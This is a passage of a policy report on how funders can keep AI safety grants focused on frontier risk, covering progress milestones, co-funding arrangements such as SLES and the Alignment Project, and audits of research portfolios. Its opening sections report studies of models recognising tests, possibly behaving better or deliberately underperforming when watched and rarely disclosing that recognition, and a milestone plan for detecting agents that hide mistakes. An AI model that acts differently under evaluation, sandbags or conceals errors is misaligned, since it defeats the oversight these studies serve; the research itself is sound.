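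Better scoring can reduce the influence of capability on safety scores. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight AI systems that operate phones and found that one safety score had a correlation of 0.91 with general capability, compared with 0.24 for a conditional version of the score.

A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability.

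However, a model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models in which detection and changes in behaviour could diverge substantially. Researchers also can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

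The limits of benchmarks matter most in research on deception and loss of control, where the worry is that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found signs that models recognise many prompts in existing deception datasets as tests. A team could therefore choose the right topic, score very well on a published dataset and still learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

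### Do grants pay for different research?

Publication pressure might partly explain any difference between the topics companies and universities study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies were most influential in alignment and in testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues think the companies neglect harms from products already in use. A funder concerned with frontier risk could instead worry that the universities do too little work on alignment and testing.

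Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers and interpretability for 24 per cent. Only one paper involved building small models designed to deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study them, and none concerned risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues expected both areas to progress slowly without outside funding. Their list is now more than two years old, and companies don't publish everything they do.

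Neither comparison shows what work grants funded. Both teams sorted papers by where the authors worked, and a university paper may have had government, foundation or company funding, or none. Neither team studied non-profit groups such as Apollo Research separately. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses a better method, based on the funding acknowledgements in papers. But it covers AI research in general, and there seems to be no similar study of safety research, so it is unknown whether grant-funded safety work differs in topic from the work of companies and non-profits.

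### What to ask for in a progress report

A funder can reduce the pressure by asking for evidence other than papers and benchmark scores. The most direct way is to agree on milestones tied to the threat model before the money goes out. For the project on hidden mistakes, they might look like this:

| Month | Milestone | What would count against the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A test in which agents can either report a mistake or hide it | Reviewers can't agree on which cases are concealment |
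| 12 | Results from two current frontier models | Neither model hides anything, even with a reason to |
| 24 | A detector that catches 80 per cent of hidden mistakes with few false alarms | It fails on a model that the team didn't use to build it |
| 36 | An outside group repeats the result on a newer model | A simple keyword search works just as well |

Finding no concealment by month 12 wouldn't be drift, so the next payment should depend on whether the team ran a good test, not on the result. Paying for exciting results would tempt the team to make the hidden mistakes easier to find. The team should also be able to revise the milestones if the models change, as long as it explains why.

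Grantees should report negative results, because conferences accept few of them. A negative result can also come from an experiment too weak to detect an effect, so grantees should state how large an effect theirs could have detected. Wang and colleagues, for example, found no clear link between safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. They reported that with about 20 models they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or more, so a weaker one might still exist.

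Replications are a good use of a small, separate budget. A programme that spends $10 million could set aside $500,000 for ten replications at $50,000 each. Students get less credit for repeating someone else's work, so the funder may have to hire research engineers or pay an evaluation group to do it. The replicators should also try a second scoring method, because the choice of method can greatly affect the results.

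Tests on current frontier models would show whether an approach still works. Reports of these tests should give the exact model, date and settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text they examined stated the date of the test. They propose that funders make grants conditional on this kind of disclosure and provide access to models. Teams researching deception should also check whether the model recognised the test.

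Use by a developer or evaluator is harder to fake than a citation. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards using its test results. Methods can also move from research into evaluations. Li and colleagues note that pre-release alignment evaluations have already included prompts asking a model whether it is in a test, and cite Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, as an example.

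Adoption by companies can also be a misleading measure of how much a method improves safety. Companies took up training from human feedback partly because it makes their products more useful, and they may ignore a method that only improves safety. A grantee should say what decision the work changed, such as whether to delay a release or place a new restriction on an agent. Theoretical research may not influence any decision for years, so it needs other milestones.

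Students would still need to publish papers. A funder could allow up to a fifth of the project's time for publishable work on ready-made datasets, and pay for a fourth year of the student's salary so that they can build the new test without giving up a career. The fourth year would make each grant more expensive, so the programme would support fewer teams.

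## Using philanthropic co-funding as a check

An agency may have little reason to adopt relevance gates, specialist reviewers or stricter progress reports unless a funder asks for them. A private donor with a specific purpose can do this through co-funding, by adding money to a public programme in return for a say in its scope, reviewers or reporting. The donor also gains advantages that few foundations have, such as NSF's reach across American universities.

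The value of co-funding depends on how much the donor can change the agency's spending. Suppose an agency has $15 million for AI research and would spend 10 per cent of it, or $1.5 million, on frontier risk. A donor has $5 million and could spend all of it directly on frontier risk, bringing the total to $6.5 million. If the donor gives the money to the agency instead, the joint programme has to spend 32.5 per cent of its $20 million on frontier risk to match that total. Spending 50 per cent would put $3.5 million more into frontier risk than if the donor had acted alone, while spending 20 per cent would put in $2.5 million less.

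### The SLES partnership

The dollar amounts in that example roughly match those of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but the percentages are invented. Open Philanthropy said its $5 million would go to research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, a description as broad as NSF's own. Only the grant's category pointed to frontier risk, so it is unclear whether the foundation ever asked NSF for a narrower programme.

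The donors probably had the most influence during the year of negotiations before the call came out. NSF wrote that the programme built on the "joint goals" of the agency, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, but no public document shows who proposed which sentence of the call.

After that, NSF ran both the review and the awards. The donors could watch the process and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. NSF also promised them each project's annual and final reports. It barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support, which protected applicants from favouritism.

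These terms let the donors notice drift but gave them no way to stop it. If they had seen the first panel favour robotics over language models, they would have had several months to complain before the second deadline. NSF used the same text for both deadlines, so any complaint they made did not change the written scope. The donors may have had further rights under a private agreement, and NSF had some reason to listen to them because they might give again.

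### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives partners a larger role in its Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The partners include Canadian and Australian government bodies, ARIA, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The UK government invited them to contribute grants, cloud computing or venture capital, and it promoted alignment research partly as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption.

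The call was much narrower than that pitch. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. Work on data privacy or software security qualified only if applicants linked it to AI safety and security risks, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). UK AISI told alignment researchers that it had also deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

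Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Experts called research sponsors assessed it for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. A proposal had to pass all five tests, so it could be rejected for irrelevance alone. The sponsors then helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals. To avoid bias, a separate panel assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* adds that each funder could score applications by its own criteria, but doesn't explain how much those scores counted.

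UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If it spent the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is developing an AI system designed to be safe and easy to inspect. Another went to economists who will study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control.

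A third example is harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop. They will examine whether it speeds up training and improves performance, and whether it can steer models towards safer behaviour. Only the question about safer behaviour bears directly on frontier risk, so a funder should check that the team doesn't spend most of its time on speed and performance.

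Some roles overlapped, as often happens in a small field. UK AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, among the advisers who guide the project's direction. There is no sign that he took part in the decision, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest.

The Alignment Project is good evidence that a coalition can fund a narrow call for research. It is weaker evidence that donors can correct a broad call, because the institute running the project was already worried about misaligned AI, and the partners mostly added money to a purpose they shared.

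### Two programmes with corporate partners

NSF and Amazon each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years to their joint programme on fairness in AI, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The programme shows how an agency can limit a partner's influence, though it isn't a case of drift, because nobody justified it by frontier risk.

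Under NSF's 2021 call, Amazon had less access to the review than Open Philanthropy later had to the SLES review. It could not observe the review or see any proposals, and NSF gave it only totals, such as how many proposals had received each rating. Amazon had more power after the awards. It paid its share directly to each winning team through a contract or gift, could require reports, calls and site visits, and received a royalty-free licence to any inventions. NSF told teams not to give Amazon confidential information.

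In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure for agents, and oversight. The funders strongly influenced the scope, since the three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

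Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes "philanthropic fit" among its selection criteria, meaning that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. For example, a team proposing a better identity check for shopping agents would have to explain why retailers wouldn't pay for it. This directly tests whether the work would happen anyway, and NSF had no similar criterion in SLES.

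| | Who set the scope | What partners see of the proposals | Who makes the awards | What partners get afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | NSF and the donors, in unknown proportions | Proposals and unattributed reviews | NSF | NSF's project reports |
| NSF and Amazon | Jointly agreed topic | Totals only | NSF | Amazon's own reports and meetings |
| Alignment Project | AISI, with outside advisers | Applications, which they may score | A selection board | Terms vary by funder |
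| Multi-agent call | The funders | Applications | The funders | Terms vary by funder |

### Objections and replies

A donor with enough influence to keep a public programme to its purpose can also move it away from what the public wants. Open Philanthropy is unelected, and its $5 million may have influenced how NSF spent three times as much public money. The usual reply is that officials remain accountable because they publish the terms and make the final decisions. This is a good defence of SLES, but the officials' control is also why its donors could do so little about drift. Any stronger check will be harder to defend on these grounds. Limiting a donor's special conditions to its own share of the money would be a reasonable compromise.

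The objection is more serious when the donor sells the products under study. Amazon's image recognition software had performed badly on darker-skinned faces in an MIT study, though the company disputed the findings. In VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington complained that Amazon was borrowing the prestige of NSF's peer review, and suggested that it "just give money to the National Science Foundation" instead. In *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019) argued that companies should not frame research on how their own systems affect society, and called for more public funding.

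Government Technology also reported a worry that Amazon would learn what its potential critics were working on. NSF's 2021 terms largely dealt with this by withholding proposals from the company. The terms did less to address Weber's complaint, because Amazon still had a separate agreement with every team. Formal rules also can't prevent researchers from avoiding a topic that might embarrass a future funder. NSF announced 13 projects in 2022, and none of their titles mentions facial recognition. This is very weak evidence of avoidance, because it covers only one of three years and NSF chose the winners.

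Excluding companies from research on frontier risk would hamper it, because they have much of the money and control access to the models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a partial solution. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, and said the money did not influence selection but let the institute fund more projects it had already vetted. At the average grant size, that would pay for about 12 projects. A company that joins after a funder has written the call and reviewed the proposals has little chance to influence either, at least in that round.

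A programme that depends on one donor may end when that donor loses interest. Having more donors reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee continuity. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project, which UK AISI expected to open that summer. The project had 16 named backers but later closed to applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

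Public money can also merely replace private money. If a foundation was about to give a team £500,000 and the government pays instead, the team does the same research. Research on frontier risk still gains if the foundation spends the £500,000 on another relevant project, but not if the money goes to something unrelated. Private money can likewise replace public money if an agency cuts its own contribution when a donor arrives.

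Funders have some defences against this. The UK AI Security Institute made it a condition of its Challenge Fund that projects would not otherwise happen, and it required Alignment Project applicants to declare other funding. Neither rule is evidence of what the funders themselves would have done. A donor could ask for the agency's planned budget before offering anything, then make the gift conditional on the agency keeping to it.

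### Funding a team directly

A donor can avoid most of these problems by not involving the government. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is 32 times its grant to NSF and eight times the planned budget of SLES. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

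Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental research on alignment, and to look for evidence of why alignment might be hard. It has little opportunity to drift into work on self-driving cars, because the donor chose the team for this purpose and no panel of roboticists will reinterpret that purpose.

The disadvantages are considerable, though. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, although Resolution hopes to find others. A large grant to one team also relies on that team's judgement, whereas a competition can support dozens of ideas and draw in academics who have never worked on the subject. Resolution is meant to pass a small part of the grant on to others, which helps a little but gives Resolution some of the donor's power over the field.

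Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions are sensible for a growing organisation, but they concern its ability to spend the money rather than whether its research is working. Coefficient Giving may have asked for research milestones privately. If it didn't, it has less formal protection against slow drift than the Alignment Project, which pays most grantees monthly in arrears after they report on milestones.

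Direct funding is probably better when a donor knows which team it wants to fund. Co-funding makes more sense when the donor wants to bring in new researchers or influence a much larger public budget, as long as the agency will accept meaningful terms.

### Terms a co-funder could seek

The donor should first agree with the agency on exclusions and have them printed in the call for proposals. In SLES, Open Philanthropy could have asked that its $5 million pay only for projects on frontier models, while NSF applied its broader standard to the rest of the funding. At the maximum award sizes, this would have guaranteed three to six such projects. The agency would have to keep its other spending on frontier risk steady, or the guaranteed projects might replace ones it would have funded anyway.

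A relevance reviewer would apply those exclusions to proposals. The donor and agency could jointly choose someone from outside both organisations and publish the reviewer's name after the awards are made. The reviewer would score only relevance to frontier risk. The agency could overrule a low score but would have to give the donor its reasons in writing. This would leave the decision with public officials while making drift harder to overlook.

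Releasing the money in stages would give the donor some power after signing. Open Philanthropy could have paid $2.5 million for the first SLES round and the rest after seeing what that round funded. Splitting the money between rounds would be better than splitting it within a project, because universities can't easily hire a doctoral student on money that may not arrive. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for long projects one year at a time, but the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that it can pay for some posts in advance where a university requires this.

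Finally, the donor should insist on a published audit by someone independent of both funders. The audit should list each project's full cost and how much each funder paid. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the agency's public award budgets leave out Amazon's money. If Amazon paid half of a $1 million project, an outsider who relied on those budgets would count it as $500,000. At 1 per cent of the budget, an audit of SLES would have cost $200,000.

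## What earlier audits of research spending found

A portfolio audit systematically classifies a funder's grants to see what the money paid for. Nobody seems to have published one that measures drift away from frontier risk. But analysts have checked similar claims about nanotechnology, trustworthy AI and climate aid, and Senate staff have searched NSF's grants for ideology. The results depended heavily on how strictly the auditors read a label and how much they knew about each project.

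### Nanotechnology risk research in 2006

As part of the US nanotechnology initiative, federal agencies reported spending $37.7 million in fiscal 2006 on research into the technology's risks. Each agency decided for itself which of its projects were "primarily directed" at understanding or managing those risks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the projects that agencies had classed as nanotechnology risk research. In 2008 it found that 22 of the 119 projects did not belong in that category, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). If those 22 received average funding, about $7 million of the total, or nearly a fifth, went to other work.

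The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, gives a much lower figure of $13 million in *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*. Its chief science adviser explained the method to a House committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008). The group started from a different list, the 246 projects in a government strategy published in February 2008. Officials had valued that research at $68 million. The group's analysts read the published abstracts, sorted the projects into four levels and looked up budgets in public sources.

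| Relevance | What it meant | A project at this level |
|---|---|---|
| High | Specifically and explicitly about risk | How carbon nanotubes affect the lungs |
| Substantial | Mainly about uses or basic science, but with substantial and explicit relevance to risk | Nanoparticles that carry drugs into tumours |
| Some | Mainly about uses or basic science, with some relevance to risk | A fibre-optic glucose sensor |
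| Marginal | Uses or basic science that inform the study of risk only slightly | A national laboratory for high magnetic fields |

The 62 highly relevant projects received an estimated $12.8 million. Adding the substantially relevant ones brought the total to $28.9 million. In the group's larger inventory, which included projects that the government's list had missed, the two totals were $20.4 million and $37.8 million. The last figure nearly matches the agencies' own, although it covers different projects. A defensible total could therefore have fallen almost anywhere between about $13 million and $38 million, depending on the list and threshold chosen.

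A single large entry can also affect the results more than dozens of small ones. The magnet laboratory had estimated annual funding of $28.6 million, and moving it from the lowest level to the highest would have more than tripled the group's main figure.

Maynard published the whole list, so readers can dispute individual decisions. For example, the highly relevant group includes $948,159 for a programme on "border asthma", whose title doesn't mention nanotechnology. More than a dozen entries in that group have no dollar figure, in some cases perhaps because the project received nothing in 2006. Maynard told the committee that any assessment without public data on each project was "worthless", and criticised the government for publishing neither budgets nor relevance ratings for its 246 projects.

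The group was not neutral. Maynard wanted at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research money to go to risk research, and had spent five years developing such research at the government's workplace safety institute. About 20 of the highly relevant projects belonged to that institute. An unbiased reader would also expect this, since worker safety is the institute's mission, but readers can check it only because the list of projects was published.

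### The same problem four years later

GAO attributed the errors largely to missing guidance. The White House budget office had defined the risk category but had not explained how to decide what a project was "primarily" about, or how to divide a project that fit two categories. GAO recommended better instructions in 2008. The White House science office generally agreed with GAO's findings, but nobody had issued the new instructions by February 2012.

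GAO then examined 236 projects that seven agencies had reported as risk research for fiscal 2010. After reading project data and consulting officials, it concluded that 43 projects, or 18 per cent, were not clearly aimed at risk. These accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million total. GAO's wording was cautious, and some of the 43 may have belonged in the category.

Nearly half of the doubtful projects came from NSF, which could not clearly justify 20 of the 49 it had reported. Its officials told GAO that they had counted projects with some relevance to risk. NSF had thus stretched the label by dropping the condition that risk be a project's main purpose. The workplace safety institute had only two doubtful projects out of 49.

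The agencies also counted money differently. NSF and NIST reported only the relevant part of a mixed project, while NIH put each project's full funding into one category. For a $1 million project that was 60 per cent about risk, NSF would have reported $600,000, and NIH would have reported either $1 million or nothing.

Many of the doubtful projects used nanotechnology to make people safer, for example by cleaning up pollution or detecting germs. The same confusion could easily arise in AI, where a grant for AI software that finds cracks in bridges involves both AI and safety but doesn't address the risks of AI.

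### NSF's grants for trustworthy AI

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of NSF's AI money went to trustworthy AI, based on data from the agency's computing directorate, its main source of AI grants. The analysts searched for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP" (natural language processing). They chose broad terms so that they would miss few AI grants, and expected to discard many false matches later. The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They gave each grant a random number and took the 100 grants with the lowest numbers from each year.

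They used the titles and abstracts to assign each AI grant a main research direction, and added a second or third if the grant seemed to have several aims. Four of the directions counted as trustworthy AI. The other two were "capabilities", for work that makes AI more competent, and "applications", for work that uses existing AI in another field.

| Direction | Share of AI money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
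| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Rising from under 1% to 5% or 6% |

The analysts found no clear trend in the total. If they included grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim, the share rose to roughly 18 per cent.

The privacy figures differ slightly within the document, rising from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent in the summary and from under 1 per cent to over 6 per cent in the main text. The difference is small compared with the sampling error in a year's figure, and both versions show that privacy research grew. The Federation warned that its estimates were "neither exact nor conclusive", that it had relied on individual judgement, and that an abstract might omit aims described in the full proposal. It also gave readers access to the sample and its decision on each grant.

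Even a perfect version of this audit could not detect drift away from frontier risk, because its categories use the broad definition of AI safety. The Federation's example of robustness research is a way to help an image recognition model learn dependable patterns. If NSF moved all its robustness money from frontier models to image recognition, the robustness share would stay at 6 per cent. The Federation recommended that NSF give special attention to large models such as GPT-4, but none of its categories showed how much NSF was already spending on them. The sample also ends before the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards.

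### Donors' labels in climate aid

Researchers have checked funders' labels on a much larger scale in climate aid. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich countries, score each aid project on whether it aims to help people adapt to climate change. A 2 means adaptation is the principal objective, so the donor would not have funded the project without it. A 1 means adaptation is a "significant" objective of a project with another main purpose, and a 0 means it is not an objective.

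In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues reread the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had scored 1 or 2 for 2012.

| | Donors' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Principal objective | 1,393 projects | 874 projects |
| Significant objective | 3,807 projects | 443 projects |
| Not explicitly adaptation | 0 | 3,444 projects |
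| Too little information | 0 | 439 projects |
| Money for adaptation | $10.1 billion | $2.35 billion |

The doubtful projects included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Weikmans and colleagues suspected that many officials had confused adaptation with environmental work in general. Donors had also scored eight of the ten most expensive projects too high.

Earlier researchers had relied more on keywords and reached similar totals. Weikmans and colleagues report that in one of these studies, Germanwatch's *Different Tales from Different Countries*, 55 per cent of the 6,107 projects contained at least one of 49 chosen words. When the researchers read those projects, they found that 37 per cent had no explicit link to adaptation.

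The OECD objected to some earlier studies because public descriptions were often very short and donors might have known more about the projects. Weikmans and colleagues accepted that their own study had this weakness, but replied that the OECD's rules require a project's documents to state the adaptation objective explicitly. They had the resources for only one round of coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

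A later study suggests that the missing information mattered a great deal. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model on 4,757 of the hand-coded projects. On projects held back from training, the model gave the same score as the human coders 89.8 per cent of the time, but it correctly identified only about 56 per cent of those with adaptation as a significant objective. When applied to 46,280 projects from five large donors between 2010 and 2019, it gave 75 per cent of them a lower score than the donor had.

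To check this, the team used 117 other projects that experts had recoded for the aid charity CARE, using detailed project documents. The experts thought donors had scored 22 per cent of them too high. The language model, which had only the short descriptions, put the figure at 54 per cent. Borst and colleagues corrected for the difference with Bayes' theorem:

P(C) = P(W) × P(C | W) / P(W | C)

P(C) is the share of projects the experts would consider overreported, and P(W) is the share the model flags. P(C | W) is the chance that the experts would consider a project overreported if the model flags it, and P(W | C) is the chance that the model flags a project the experts would consider overreported. The team estimated these two chances from the 117 projects, and dividing P(C | W) by P(W | C) gave about 0.43. Multiplying P(W), which was 75 per cent, by 0.43 gives an estimate of 32 per cent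 for P(C).

The estimate has a wide range, from 20 to 48 per cent, and depends on the 117 projects being typical. CARE's wider review, *Climate Adaptation Finance Fact or Fiction* (Hattle, 2021), draws on reports from only six countries. Still, the correction cut the estimate by more than half. The model's accuracy of nearly 90 per cent did not guard against the error, because it measured agreement with human coders who had also read only short descriptions. A model trained on the labels of strict coders will apply the same strictness to 46,000 projects.

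Description length can also distort comparisons between funders. Japan's descriptions had a median of 78 characters, compared with 315 for the other donors, and Borst and colleagues warned that this might partly explain Japan's high rate of apparent overreporting. An audit of AI safety funding that compared a foundation's one-line grant notices with NSF's long abstracts would have the same problem.

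Donors may also have had a motive to score generously. Weikmans and colleagues cite Michaelowa and Michaelowa, who found that overreporting was related to political pressure on governments to act on climate change, measured for instance by the strength of green parties. A government under pressure to act on AI risk might label its grants just as generously, though nobody has tested this.

### The Senate's keyword list

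In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report claiming that NSF had spent over $2 billion on ideological projects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* counted 3,483 such grants, more than a tenth of those NSF made under President Biden. The committee published the list four months later with *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, and accused the projects of promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda".

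Cruz's staff had searched grant descriptions for 699 terms, according to ProPublica. Its journalists asked one of the models behind ChatGPT to explain how each grant fitted the accusation, then read many of the descriptions themselves, particularly where the model had no explanation. They found a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved, which apparently made the list because its description used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. Another grant, for sensors to detect infectious diseases, had a description that repeatedly used "POC" for "point of care", but the abbreviation can also mean "people of color".

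Some of the matching words came from NSF rather than the applicant. ProPublica found that the words that likely put a study of flooding in Houston on the list came from NSF's standard description of the funding programme, which the agency wrote during President Trump's first term. More than two dozen other grants on the list contained the same text.

ProPublica looked for mistakes, so its examples don't show how common they were. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* gives a rough estimate from a random sample of 100 grants. It classes 40 as woke science, 20 as borderline and 40 as not woke science. One person made these ratings, which the post calls subjective, by reading the abstracts in about an hour. With a sample of that size, the share of the whole database that doesn't fit the label by the same standard could be anywhere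 from about 30 to 50 per cent.

Perhaps 90 per cent of the misfits were ordinary science with a sentence about helping women or minorities. Applicants had good reason to write such sentences, because Congress lists wider participation in science among the goals of NSF's broader impacts criterion. The Federation of American Scientists had noticed similar passages in AI abstracts but did not count them as fairness research, because they concerned the research team, not a model's behaviour.

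House Science Committee Democrats, who opposed the exercise, reported that Cruz's staff had read fewer than half of the flagged grants and considered 2 per cent of those to be flagged by mistake. The gap between 2 and 40 per cent probably reflects different standards more than carelessness, since a reader who objects to any mention of diversity will find few errors in a list of grants that mention it. The Democrats also found that 14 per cent of the descriptions were duplicates, and complained that the staff had not published the code or formulas they used to sort the grants.

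Keywords would cause similar trouble in an AI audit. "Alignment" also describes a way to compare DNA sequences, and "robust" is a common word in statistics. Relabelled projects would be a larger problem, because a search for safety terms would count them all as relevant.

### Credibility and influence

GAO's work is probably the most credible of these audits, because it judged agencies by a definition they had already agreed to use and consulted officials who knew the projects. Relying on the agreed definition also limited what GAO could find, since an agency with a loose enough definition would have passed. The nanotechnology project avoided that limit by writing its own definitions, with examples of what to exclude. Those definitions had to seem fair to readers, and publishing every decision helped.

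Even the worst of the lists, the one from Cruz's staff, became easier to check once it was published. Scientists had only been able to argue about its total, but with the full list a blogger found serious problems in an hour. An audit of AI grants could publish its list and also have two people sort the same projects separately, then report how often they agreed. Reading full proposals for at least some of the grants would show whether the abstracts had misled the sorters, as short descriptions apparently did in climate aid.

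Good audits had little visible effect on spending. Reported funding for nanotechnology risk research more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, to $90 million, but GAO's later findings cast doubt on part of that increase. Even the reported sum was only about 5 per cent of nanotechnology funding, half the minimum a draft bill had proposed in 2008. There is no clear sign that the Federation's audit changed what NSF funded.

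Climate researchers may have had some influence on the rules. The OECD's *Revised Instructions for Reporting on the Climate Rio Markers* (2015) contained a task team's proposal for new scoring instructions, and the OECD was still updating its handbook in *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026). But Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* found that the vast majority of growth in climate-labelled aid had come from projects with the looser "significant" score. Aid with climate as its principal objective had grown only about as fast as aid in general.

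The Senate list had the clearest effect. NSF told a court that it had taken its search terms directly from Cruz's report, according to Higher Ed Dive, and The Hechinger Report found that many of the projects NSF later cancelled were in Cruz's database. Researchers at the University of California sued several agencies over the loss of roughly $2 billion in grants. Officials used the list despite its errors because the new administration already wanted to cut such research. A project marked "not relevant" in a published audit of AI grants could therefore lose its funding, even if the auditor only meant that it belonged in a different programme.

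## Auditing an AI grant portfolio step by step

An auditor can do most of the work of measuring drift with public records. The procedure has nine steps:

1. Write down the justification to test, and who gave it.
2. List every award.
3. Draw a random sample if there are too many awards to read.
4. Write a rubric with four levels of relevance to frontier risk.
5. Have two people score the grants separately.
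6. Resolve their disagreements, but keep the original scores.
7. Weight the scores by money.
8. Score some of the same agency's ordinary grants by the same rubric.
9. Compare what the projects published with what they proposed.

The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) is a convenient example because NSF made only 11 awards, worth $10.9 million in total, and published a short summary of each.

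### The justification and the list

NSF and Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for SLES, and the researchers it funded gave a third. Rajeev Alur organised a workshop for SLES investigators at the University of Pennsylvania, and its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), says the need for safe robots and other autonomous systems "was the catalyst" for the programme. If that was the programme's purpose, a grant for safer robots can't count as drift from it.

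Open Philanthropy justified its $5 million by citing risk from advanced AI. The $5 million was a quarter of the planned budget, so a fair test is whether at least a quarter of the money went to work relevant to that risk.

Listing the awards is easier than usual because NSF told applicants to put "SLES:" in their titles. Some abstracts also name the partnership with Open Philanthropy, including the one for Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. But universities that share a project can have separate records. Augusta's record lists $270,913 for its part of a project with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Arizona State University's record for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for its part of a project with two other universities. An auditor who treated each record as a project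 would count too many projects and understate their size.

For private funders, Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, is a good place to start. It shouldn't be the only source, because a list of grants already classed as AI safety may omit the doubtful cases auditors need to find.

### How many grants to read

A programme with 11 awards needs no sample, but an agency's whole AI portfolio usually does. If an auditor reads n grants out of N and finds that a share p of them are relevant, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

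1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The Federation of American Scientists read 100 of about 1,000 NSF grants for each year it studied. For a share of 12 per cent, the formula gives a margin of about 6 points, so the true share could be from 6 to 18 per cent. The real margin was larger because the Federation removed grants that were not about AI after drawing the sample. If half of the 100 were not about AI, 50 remained and the margin was more than 8 points. Weighting grants by money usually adds more error because one large award can change a year's result.

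If trustworthy AI's share of the money rose from 10 to 15 per cent between two years, a standard statistical test would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the change, even with 100 AI grants from each year. With 50 from each year, the chance falls to about one in eight. The Federation saw no clear trend in the share, but with its samples it could easily have missed an increase of that size.

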